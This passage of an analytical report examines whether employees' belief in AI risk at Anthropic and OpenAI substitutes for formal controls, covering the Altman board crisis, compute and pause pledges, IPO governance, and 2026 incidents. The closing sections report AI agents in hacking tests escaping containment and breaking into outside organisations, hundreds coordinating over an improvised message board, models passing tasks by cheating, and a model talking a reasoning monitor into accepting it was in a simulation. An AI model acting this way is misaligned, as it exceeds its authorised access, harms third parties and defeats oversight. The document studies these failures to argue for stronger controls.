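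Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the letter, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. A copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), saved that day, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The total had reached 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026).

Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz quotes, compared the signatures on the first evening with the number of people who listed each company as their employer on LinkedIn:

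| Company | Share who signed | Staff on LinkedIn | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |

LinkedIn's employee count seems a little high, because Anthropic reported only 5,300 employees two months later. Even so, Anthropic's staff were about three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's, which fits what insiders say about the two companies. Mowshowitz notes that far more than 4% of the best-known people signed. This fits Marks's claim about seniority, but Mowshowitz thinks the organizers concentrated on senior people, which would also explain the pattern.

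The share of employees who signed the letter is very weak evidence of how many are worried. At a company where 10% signed, 60% of the staff might be worried, with one in six of them signing, or only 15% might be worried, with two in three signing. People who didn't sign may not have been worried, may not have heard about the letter, or may have thought it was too weak.

Signing didn't require much agreement, and three signatories from OpenAI held different views on slowing AI development. Dean Ball said he did not know whether or when slowing down might be necessary, but wanted a plan in case it was. Vie McCoy opposed stopping. Micah Carroll thought the world might urgently need a coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban on AI development.

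Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a longtime source of warnings about AI, accused the letter's signatories of understating the danger. They had written that a good future "is not guaranteed", although by his account experts disagree about whether the chance of destroying civilization is 2–20% or above 90%. He said a bridge with comparable odds of collapse would be closed immediately. Mowshowitz thought the vagueness was deliberate and worthwhile, because a blunter letter would have attracted fewer signatures. He may well be right about the politics, but wording that people with very different fears can accept doesn't show how worried each signatory is.

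The letter is better evidence about what worried staff think they need. The signatories wrote that competitive pressure discourages every company from slowing down alone. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many of them wanted the option of a pause, with support from a third party, rather than a pause itself. More than a thousand employees thus told the public that their own concern, and their employers', would not be enough to slow AI down when it mattered, and asked for something much closer to a formal control that would bind everyone.

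### Hiring for belief

A company can try to hire people who care about AI risk. According to Axios' *Scoop*, every candidate at Anthropic has a culture interview with an employee nominated for the task. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if the company someday gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Others remembered a milder question about safety decisions that might reduce revenue. Candidates also describe a moral dilemma they have faced and how they handled it. A former employee said interviewers work from suggested questions but don't have to follow a script.

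Daniela Amodei has said Anthropic has had a culture interview since its first day. The stock question seems newer. Two former employees told Axios that it was not part of the process in their time, and anonymous posts by candidates suggest interviewers were asking it by 2025. Anthropic may have added it because the shares had become valuable enough to attract people who mainly wanted the money. A source told Axios that Dario Amodei has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons.

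It is sensible to ask job candidates whether they would mind losing their shares, but they can learn how to answer. Some candidates pay thousands of dollars for coaching before interviews at AI companies. A costly signal is an act that shows sincerity because an insincere person would find it too expensive to copy. Telling an interviewer that you wouldn't mind losing your shares is not a costly signal, because an insincere candidate can say the same without giving up any money.

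Suppose half of the applicants are sincere, and nine in ten of these give the answer the company wants. If only three in ten of the insincere applicants give it too, the share of sincere people among those who pass is

0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 75%.

Now suppose the question becomes well known and eight in ten insincere applicants learn the right answer. The share falls to

0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40) ≈ 53%,

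and the interview has become almost useless. It may also reject candid people. One person wrote anonymously that they had admitted they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and wanted to do good while building a sustainable business. The interviewer didn't seem to like this. Someone who admits an awkward truth in an interview might also admit one about a test result, so a lab should be careful about turning such people away.

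The interview also tests attitudes to money more than beliefs about AI. An applicant could happily give up her shares for the mission and still think the chance of extinction is negligible, while someone terrified of AI could be unwilling to give them up because she has a mortgage to pay.

### Growth

Anthropic needs this filter to work because it has hired so many people. Pasricha reported that its staff grew from 85 to 300 in a single year, apparently 2023. In November 2024 Amodei said that the company had grown from about 300 to 950 people in less than a year and had then deliberately slowed hiring to maintain quality, according to Contrary Research. Hiring then sped up again. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* cites the company's registration statement, which lists about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September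 2026. Amodei gave a figure of 2,500 for February 2026.

| Date | Employees | Largest share they could make up of staff on 30 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2023 | 85 | 2% |
| End of 2023 | 300 | 6% |
| End of 2024 | 940 | 18% |
| February 2026 | 2,500 | 47% |
| 30 September 2026 | 5,300 | 100% |

Even if nobody left, at least 53% of the staff in September had been there for less than eight months. The share may be higher, because *Anthropic's Secret Weapon Is Its Manic Productivity* (Olson, 2026) reported that the company had roughly 2,000 employees in early February, which would make the share 62%.

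Nobody has measured whether newcomers are less worried about AI than earlier staff. As an invented example, if 80% of the 2,500 people on staff in February were deeply worried, and 40% of the 2,800 who joined later, the number of worried people would rise from 2,000 to 3,120 while their share of the staff fell from 80% to 59%. If the company formed teams of three at random, the chance that a team had no worried member would rise from 0.8% to about 7%.

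Employees aren't spread randomly across teams, which probably makes it more likely that a lab with many people worried about AI risk still has whole teams without one. Leogao said that OpenAI had roughly doubled in size every year and that a culture inevitably splinters at that speed. People who arrive from Google or Amazon bring those companies' habits and gather with others from the same place, forming "little googletowns and amazontowns".

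Growth in headcount dilutes belief among Anthropic's staff, who also oversee far more work than they used to. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. The average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, and spent more time directing and reviewing Claude's work. Claude also helps automate evaluations and safety audits. An engineer who worries about every line she writes can't give the same attention to 45 times as many lines, however sincere she is.

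### From belief to conduct

The statements by Hubinger and Marks do show that Anthropic employees can talk publicly about the danger. This freedom is useful because someone who says publicly that her company has no plan for superintelligence is probably also willing to tell a reviewer about a bad test result. But companies choose their words differently for different audiences. Mowshowitz wrote on thezvi that the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale mentioned existential risk only briefly and made the company sound as normal as possible.

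Like the NASA engineers' risk estimates, the statements don't show what anyone would refuse to do. Hubinger may reasonably think he reduces the danger by working at one of the companies building the technology. Marks's account is a bigger problem for the idea that belief can replace controls. If the most senior people are the most worried, and the companies keep building because of money and competitors, then Anthropic's leaders are racing even though they see the danger. Hiring more people who are worried would not remove the financial or competitive pressure.

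Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a commentary by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, is more hopeful. It argues that lab employees are society's "first line of defense and its last". They are hard to replace because very few people can build a frontier model, and they understand the technology and can act faster than a government. They have used their power before, for example to push back against military contracts and ask for stronger whistleblower protections.

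This is the best argument that staff belief can affect what a company does. But in the commentary's most dramatic example, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive and the staff brought him back by threatening to leave en masse. Whatever the merits of that decision, the employees used their power to overturn a formal check on the company's leader. The commentary also concedes that perhaps no single employee could stop a release. It suggests formal structures such as a staff representative on the board, so even here staff belief seems to need some official channel.

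A lab could learn more about its own staff fairly cheaply by hiring an outside organization to survey every team anonymously each year. It could publish the response rate and the answers by seniority and length of service. Besides asking how likely a catastrophe is, the survey could ask which test results would make people refuse to work on a release, and whether they know anyone who has refused. Answers about what people would refuse to do would still be predictions. In experiments by Ziegelmeyer and his colleagues, people objected to control more strongly when objecting cost them nothing, and lab staff may likewise be more willing to refuse a launch in a survey than in practice.

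## What the companies did when safety cost money

Surveys can only record what lab staff say they would do if safety became expensive. It has become expensive a few times, and what the companies did then is a better test of whether belief in AI risk holds up under pressure to make money and grow.

### OpenAI's staff against its board

In 2023 a non-profit board controlled OpenAI. Its directors owed their duty to the mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, not to investors, and they could dismiss the chief executive. On paper this was about as strong a formal control as any lab has had. On 17 November the board used that power to dismiss Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

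The board gave the staff no examples. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered Altman a job and said it would also hire his colleagues. By the following Monday, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow him unless the directors resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who led research on controlling superintelligence, signed it three days after voting to dismiss Altman. Altman returned within a week, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

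The staff also had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital were preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, and it went ahead after he came back.

We can't tell from the evidence whether the staff chose their shares over safety. OpenAI had only 375 employees in February 2023, so at least 395 of the 770 had been there for less than ten months. At most 70 people didn't sign, so more than four in five of the newcomers did. Most newcomers had presumably earned few shares they could sell, so the share sale can't explain all the signatures, though they may have expected to sell shares later.

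Other motives fit the evidence equally well. Employees may have liked Altman, feared that the company would collapse, or been angry that nobody would explain the decision. Some may have thought that if OpenAI collapsed, a less careful lab would take the lead. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that staff had been led to believe the company was finished unless Altman returned, and that many were afraid to oppose him. Signing also carried little risk, because Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone who carried out the threat. Nearly everyone signed, in front of their colleagues, which left no large group of refusers to compare with the signatories. A secret ballot, with results broken down by how many shares people held, would have been much more informative.

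It is unclear whether the board dismissed Altman over a safety concern. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the events for the new board, and OpenAI's summary of the findings attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Both accounts could be true, because a board that can't trust what it is told about safety has a safety problem even if no product is dangerous.

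The staff overturned the board's removal of the chief executive before they could know whether the directors had used their power well. This counts against relying on staff belief, but also against the board, which had the legal power to act but no means of keeping the company running afterwards. A lab that wants its board to be able to remove a chief executive would need to prepare for the reaction, for example by agreeing in advance how the directors will explain the decision and who will take over.

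### A fifth of the computing power

Four months before the crisis, OpenAI promised to use 20% of the computing power it had secured by then for superalignment, its name for the problem of controlling AI much more capable than people. The promise covered four years. Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team working on the problem.

In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, over four years, to the work of its new Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Research on large models needs a lot of computing power, which the company could otherwise use to train and sell products. In May 2024 both leaders left and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI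 had repeatedly turned down its requests.

The wording of OpenAI's promise let the company keep it to the letter even if safety research became a tiny part of its work. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. It would then owe the team 20 units, or 5 a year if it spread them evenly over four years. If the company's supply grew to 400 units a year, those 5 units would be just over 1% of it. The promise also had no published schedule or outside auditor, so nobody could point to the day the company broke it.

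Sutskever and Leike were about as worried about AI risk as anyone at OpenAI, and Sutskever sat on the board when the company made the promise. Their belief did not get their team the computing power it was promised. A budget controlled by a separate committee might have, but only if it specified what the 20% was a share of and when the team would receive it.

### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

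In the first version of its RSP, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay a release whenever its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. This promise was much closer to a binding stop rule than OpenAI's, because it tied the pause to tests.

It always had an exception for competition, and the exception grew.

| Version | What Anthropic promised | When a rival could change the answer |
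|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | To pause or delay if safeguards fell behind | In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing recklessly towards catastrophe |
| 2.0, October 2024 | To have set safeguards in place for each level of capability | If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | To publish safety plans and reports on risk | Whenever Anthropic lacks a significant lead |

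Anthropic also made a smaller change in May 2025. Eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter tier of safeguards, it narrowed that tier's security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The company presented this as a limited change of scope, and it may have been sensible. But because Anthropic revised the standard just before having to meet it, outsiders have little reason to think the standard would have stopped a launch.

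Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, explained version 3.0 to TIME magazine. He said that Anthropic wouldn't help anyone by stopping training models, and that promising to do so alone made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. This is the less-careful-rival argument, and he may well be right that a rival would have taken the lead.

Holden Karnofsky, who had helped to develop the idea of such policies before joining Anthropic, defended the new version at more length. He argued that some of the old requirements, such as protecting a model from theft by the most capable states, were probably beyond any single company. He was also concerned that such requirements put pressure on staff to decide that a model is below the threshold, or that a weak safeguard is good enough, because any other answer would force the company to stop. The new policy therefore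 separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

Karnofsky's concern is serious and much like Holmstrom and Milgrom's point about tests that people are rewarded for passing. But Anthropic could instead have addressed it by keeping the pause and having an outsider decide whether a model had crossed the threshold.

Chris Painter of METR, which tests the capabilities of frontier models, thought the change showed that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. He worried that without clear thresholds the danger could rise slowly, with no single moment that raised the alarm. NASA's experience with the O-rings suggests he was right to worry. Painter and other critics still saw some value in the reports that Anthropic promised to publish, which should make it easier for outsiders to see what the company is doing but don't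 restrict what it does.

Anthropic announced the change twelve days after raising $30 billion from investors at a valuation of $380 billion. The timing could suggest that the money changed the policy. Kaplan attributed the change to competition, which would have been just as fierce if the staff had owned no shares. The two explanations are hard to separate, because a company that falls behind loses both income and influence. Either way, belief in the danger wasn't enough to keep the pledge in place, since the people who dropped it were among the most worried in the industry.

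Anthropic has kept revising the policy, most recently in August 2026, according to Eastern Eye's *Anthropic devoted 80 pages of its IPO filing to warning investors*.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November. Zinner (2026) calculated in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the public offering and a private sale to seven technology companies raised nearly $120 billion, of which Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion. The market valued the company at about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day, though Nolan reported that its value later fell towards $1 trillion.

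Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety might cost them money. It said that its public-benefit purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. It also admitted that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals, as Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reported. The prospectus also praised the company's culture as one in which "frontier AI capability and safety are mutually reinforcing", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Capability and safety probably do often reinforce each other, but the first two warnings concern the times when they don't, which is when a lab needs restraint.

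Anthropic also treated its culture as something it could lose. newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, a Greek account of the prospectus, lists three things the company thought could pull it away from its mission and so damage its culture: competitive pressure, the departure of senior people and very fast growth. Companies put almost anything that might go wrong into the risk section of a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't show that Anthropic expects this damage. Still, the company itself named these three ways it could fail the third condition, and two of them were already present.

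Delaying a model release is expensive. More than 80% of a recent quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old, so a lab that stops releasing models can't expect its old ones to bring in enough revenue for long. Anthropic also has about $70.7 billion of contractual commitments, mostly for computing, due in the year after 30 September 2026. That is about $5.9 billion a month, whether or not it releases anything.

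However, Anthropic now has enough money to wait. It had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and the share sale raised another $117 billion. Together these would cover commitments at that rate for more than three years, even with no revenue. They wouldn't cover its total commitments, which come to roughly $900 billion over a much longer period. But if Anthropic decides against a six-month delay in 2027, it will be hard to argue that it couldn't afford one.

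Mowshowitz, reviewing Anthropic's prospectus for thezvi, thought the company was understating its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. On his reading, Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators even if other companies don't, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. It also told investors it would lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to build better AI. Shareholders who bought on that basis could reasonably complain if the company later decided that using AI this way was too dangerous.

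### Who can overrule whom

Anthropic shareholders who complain won't be able to do much about the company's decisions. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes five classes of stock, which divide power quite differently from money.

| Class | Main holders | Vote | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders, among others | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
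| F | The seven founders, through one share held by a joint company | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The LTBT, through one share | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain special matters | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google, and a charitable fund | None, except where the law requires one | Yes |

The general vote elects the other three directors, so the founders can choose them regardless of how the public votes. Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share. If there is no majority among them, the share is cast the way the public votes. The share disappears once the joint company has had fewer than three of the founders for 90 days. Until then, the founders could give away 98% of their shares and keep control. Before this, Anthropic's leaders had no extra votes, according to The Information's *Anthropic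 Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*.

This protects the founders' beliefs from investors quite well. An activist fund can't buy shares and demand an earlier launch. Amazon and Google, which owned 14.6% and 13.4% of the company after the offering, have no general vote either, but they do have rights under their contracts to supply its computing power. Zinner points out that there is no evidence a supplier has used such rights to pressure Anthropic.

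But the Class F share doesn't protect anyone from the founders. If all seven sincerely believe the company must move faster, the share helps them do it. The LTBT is supposed to check them, and it has real power because it elects most of the board. It can't dismiss the chief executive itself, and it has no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). It would have to act through the directors it chose, who could presumably dismiss him as OpenAI's board dismissed Altman.

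In October 2026 the trust had one empty seat and four members: the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The members may be excellent judges of character, but someone, probably from Anthropic, would have to explain to them why a strange result in a deception test mattered.

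The chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official make up the safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Because the trust controls the board, stock exchange rules don't require the board's nominating committee to be independent, and Daniela Amodei sits on it. Existing trustees choose new ones, but they must tell the nominating committee in advance. These arrangements don't give the founders a veto over the trust, but they leave less distance between an overseer and the people it oversees than Caputo wanted.

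The Class E shares are the closest any lab has come to giving staff belief a formal role in its governance. Mowshowitz found that the number of Class E votes an employee gets depends almost entirely on how many shares she has pledged to charity. This makes some sense, because a person who has promised to give away most of her money has less to gain from a reckless launch, and the safety-minded early employees have the most shares to pledge. Their votes may count for more than those of the thousands who joined in 2026, so rapid hiring won't dilute their influence as quickly.

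On Mowshowitz's reading, however, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Class E would then check the founders only when the staff disagree with them. If the staff sided with the founders against the trust, as nearly everyone at OpenAI sided with Altman against the board, they would remove a check instead of adding one. Anthropic's staff would only need to vote, without threatening to resign as OpenAI's employees did.

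### Shares and charitable pledges

Most employees of a frontier lab are also investors in it. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reported that in May 2025 Anthropic offered to buy back up to a fifth of the shares of anyone who had worked there for at least two years, up to $2 million each. The price valued the company at $61.5 billion. An employee who owned $10 million of shares and sold as many as she could would have kept $8 million. Eighteen months later, at the closing price on the first day of trading, those remaining shares would have been worth about $150 million, even if new investors had diluted her stake by a third.

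Owning shares probably affects how some employees read an ambiguous test result, even if they aren't thinking about money. The experiments on self-serving bias found that people lean towards their own side without noticing, and tens of millions of dollars is a stronger incentive than a $3 bonus. Shares can also make people reluctant to speak, and OpenAI once had non-disparagement terms that put former employees' shares at risk.

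The seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. This is much better evidence of sincerity than an interview answer, because few people who only wanted to be rich would promise it. But it is evidence that they are generous, not that they are careful.

A pledge to give money away also changes the financial incentive without removing it. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts Dario Amodei's holding at about 245 million shares, worth roughly $20.4 billion at the offer price of $83. If he gives away 80%, he will keep about $4.1 billion and charities will receive $16.3 billion. If delaying a model by three months permanently cut the share price by 5%, he would lose about $200 million, which would make no difference to how he lives, and the charities would lose about $810 million. If a good charity can save a life for $5,000, the charities' loss would mean around 163,000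 fewer lives saved.

A selfish person might be ashamed to let his own $200 million influence a safety decision, but a conscientious person might feel obliged to consider the 163,000 lives. The pledge can therefore make a temptation feel like a duty, which people don't usually guard against. The same applies to employees who have pledged shares, and to Anthropic's charitable fund, whose 847 million shares were worth about $70 billion at the offer price.

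Someone who took extinction seriously would still have good reason to delay. There are about 8 billion people, so a delay that led to 163,000 deaths would be worth it if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than 1 in 49,000. Hubinger puts the chance of everyone dying within a decade above 10%, so by his estimate a delay would need to remove only a tiny part of the danger. Anyone can look up the share price, but nobody can measure whether three months of extra testing lowers the risk by 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million, so a small, sincere bias in estimating that reduction is enough to reverse the decision.

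A lab could deal with some of this by giving the final decision on a release to people who have no shares and no pledges that depend on shares. The LTBT's members already meet both conditions, but their role doesn't include approving releases.

### When the companies did pay

Labs have sometimes given up money for safety. Anthropic held back the first version of Claude in 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and took most of the new market. Anthropic had no Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) at the time, so no written rule required it to wait. If the company's account is right, this is the best example of belief in AI risk replacing a formal control.

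This account comes from Anthropic, which may also have had ordinary reasons to wait, as a small research company without much of a product team. It had 85 employees at the start of 2023. Nobody knew then how much a chatbot would be worth, so by waiting the company gave up a chance of success but did not disappoint shareholders who had already paid for it. The decision shows that belief can restrain a small company with little to lose, but Anthropic is now larger and has more to lose.

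A more recent decision shows more clearly that money and competition don't always determine what a company does. In February 2026, the same month it dropped its promise to pause, Anthropic refused to let the U.S. Defense Department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The government cut the company off and called it a risk to the military's supply chain, and OpenAI quickly reached an agreement with the department. Anthropic was valued at hundreds of billions of dollars, and it could easily have argued that it was better for a careful company to hold the contract than a less careful one, but it still refused. However, the uses it refused are not the catastrophe that most worries its staff.

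It is hard to say whether belief or a rule made the difference. Anthropic had already written both limits into its terms, so its leaders had something specific to defend, and breaking either limit would have been obvious. But they still had to choose to defend the limits, since they gave up the promise to pause even though it was also in writing.

The stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 had a clearer cause. Anthropic's tests could not rule out that the model would help someone with basic technical training make a biological or chemical weapon, and under the RSP that was reason enough to add the safeguards. They include filters that check what users ask for, which Dario Amodei has written account for close to 5% of the cost of answering requests on some models. Worried staff had written the rule and designed the tests, but nobody then had to win an argument about whether the danger justified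 the expense.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 also followed a test. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reported that OpenAI held the model back after it did poorly in safety evaluations. The model, which OpenAI had planned to release to the public in October, did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorized to do. By most accounts OpenAI's staff are less worried about extinction than Anthropic's, so a lab doesn't seem to need widespread belief in that risk to give up a launch.

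The test result probably wasn't OpenAI's only reason for holding the model back. The company was under investigation after its agents had attacked another company that summer, and another accident would have been very expensive. The loss from holding the model back was also limited, since GPT-6 Astra was already on sale and by late October Mowshowitz was expecting a version 6.2. The public record doesn't make clear whether a rule required the decision or OpenAI's leaders made it after seeing the results.

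It is also hard to tell whether OpenAI is delaying its share listing mainly for safety. Altman has suggested that the company won't go ahead for now because of growing safety risks, according to the Los Angeles Times. Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI is putting the listing off until 2027 to see how the market receives other listings. To learn which reason mattered more, outsiders would have to see what OpenAI does if the market is favorable and the risks remain.

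## The 2026 incidents at labs whose staff took the risk seriously

In 2026, AI agents at Anthropic and OpenAI broke into other organizations' computers without permission. An agent is a model that works through a long task by itself, using tools such as a command line. Each time, the company was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, to learn what safeguards the models needed.

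Greed is a poor explanation for these incidents. The company gained no money from a break-in during a test, and the people who run such tests presumably think powerful models could be dangerous. Rushing may have made mistakes more likely, but the incidents are mainly evidence about the fourth condition, whether worried people catch their own honest mistakes.

### What Anthropic missed

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Anthropic began checking its own tests two days later. It searched 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet, and by the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organizations. The tests ran in an environment belonging to Irregular, an outside company. According to its instructions, Claude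 had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Schuett had warned of similar gaps between teams within a single company.

The three incidents went back to April. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR to examine, Anthropic found some that its first search had missed. These led it to a fourth incident, from January, which it described in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The faulty tests had therefore been running since January at the latest, and about six months passed before either company knew about the open connection.

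Several ordinary checks were missing:

- Nobody had carefully confirmed that the environment was sealed before the tests began.
- No monitor watched these runs live, so nothing could end them when they went wrong.
- Anthropic generally had software review only a sample of transcripts, after the tests had finished.
- Claude's instructions set no limits on which systems it could attack.

Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment.

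In early April, Anthropic's security team decided that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, sent some researchers to work on safeguards, and paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work. Anthropic still didn't find the faulty tests. "What this work missed was evaluations," it wrote, above all those run by outside partners. Concern had made its staff look much harder, but mostly at dangers they already had in mind, such as well-equipped attackers and the agents that employees used every day.

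Human reviewers at Anthropic also weakened an existing check. The company's software flagged training tasks that a model could pass by cheating, but reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so faulty tasks stayed in training longer. Anthropic suspects that such tasks contributed to the incidents.

In a separate lapse, the bioweapon filters that Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 did not cover contractors' chats for the first eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This happened even though Anthropic had a written rule and staff who believed in it.

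### What OpenAI's staff saw

At OpenAI, people noticed warnings and the tests went on. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules | The leaders who handled the July alarm did not know how much this mattered |
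| 27 June | An alarm, which responders traced to agents in a hacking test | On-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required |
| 5 July | Signs that agents had taken control of an internal server | Staff took the server offline and rebuilt it, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face's announcement of a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the break-in affected its data |
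| 19 July | Another alarm | Staff stopped the test and, a day later, connected it to Hugging Face |

The agents got back onto the internet on 8 July, a day after the tests resumed, and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signs should have triggered an earlier response.

These events could have happened even if everyone involved took the danger seriously. The test measured hacking, so responders who found agents hacking on 27 June may have thought the test was working. Rebuilding the server may then have made a restart feel safe, a quick version of the normalization of deviance. OpenAI doesn't say how much its on-call staff feared AI, but an engineer who was very worried about superintelligence could have given the same advice. Rules like those on an aircraft carrier's deck would have required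 the staff to stop the test first.

OpenAI also had a control that might have worked. Its software for reading models' written reasoning already covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but not these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident.

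Assigning someone the tedious job of removing broken tasks from the test might also have prevented much of the trouble. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those were impossible. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack, 93% were among those 198.

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could redact non-public information. METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions.

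However, METR's remit covered the agents but not OpenAI's handling of its own investigation, so the account of what staff saw and decided rests on OpenAI's word. METR also admitted that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected some judgement calls in drafting, though it stood by its conclusions. The auditors in Gujarat faced a similar but much cruder pressure.

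### What the companies added

| Purpose | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Stop work while fixing the problem | Paused outside hacking tests, briefly paused internal ones, and paused higher-risk training for several weeks | Paused some training of models meant for release, and in late August was still holding back its largest planned run |
| Catch trouble live | A classifier that blocks an escape attempt, ends the task and alerts a person | Required monitoring of reasoning in all training and tests with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
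| Keep agents contained | Stronger isolation for high-risk tests | Stronger isolation, with separate network controls |
| Settle who decides | Required outside testers to end any run that breaks its limits | Began writing clearer rules on who can stop a run or approve restarting it |
| Bring in outsiders | An eight-week METR investigation, which both sides can agree to extend | The six-day investigation by METR and Redwood |

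OpenAI also moved staff to security, safety and alignment. Anthropic had moved its 150 engineers before it knew about the incidents, so that move was not a response to them.

Apart from the extra staff, these measures are formal controls. Anthropic's classifier ends a task whether or not the engineer on duty is worried. Neither company proposed to prevent the next incident by hiring people who care more about AI risk. The people closest to the incidents evidently didn't think concern would be enough, though this doesn't show that culture was irrelevant, because companies tend to list technical fixes after a technical failure.

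Under one of its new rules, OpenAI expects responders to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a alarm of the highest severity is false. On 27 June, the on-call staff seem to have followed the opposite default, continuing unless they had a reason to stop. A rule like this could have helped Thiokol's engineers on the night before the Challenger launch.

New controls can have blind spots. When Anthropic replayed its incidents, its live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the case that worried Anthropic most. In that case, Claude Mythos 5 had concluded that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted its argument.

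The pauses became formal controls only once somebody ordered them. Neither company has pointed to an existing rule that required the pauses, so they depended on leaders who were willing to lose time. That willingness is some evidence that belief in AI risk matters, though leaders who cared only about lawsuits might also have ordered the pauses.

### Why the incidents can't rank the two companies

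Insiders describe Anthropic's staff as more worried about AI than OpenAI's. If worry prevented accidents, we might expect Anthropic to have had fewer of them, but whether it did depends on what we count. Anthropic reported four incidents, while OpenAI had one, a large attack by its agents on Hugging Face. OpenAI's count rises by a few if we include the other services its agents misused along the way. However, Anthropic's incidents involved only seven test runs, while about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the Hugging Face attack.

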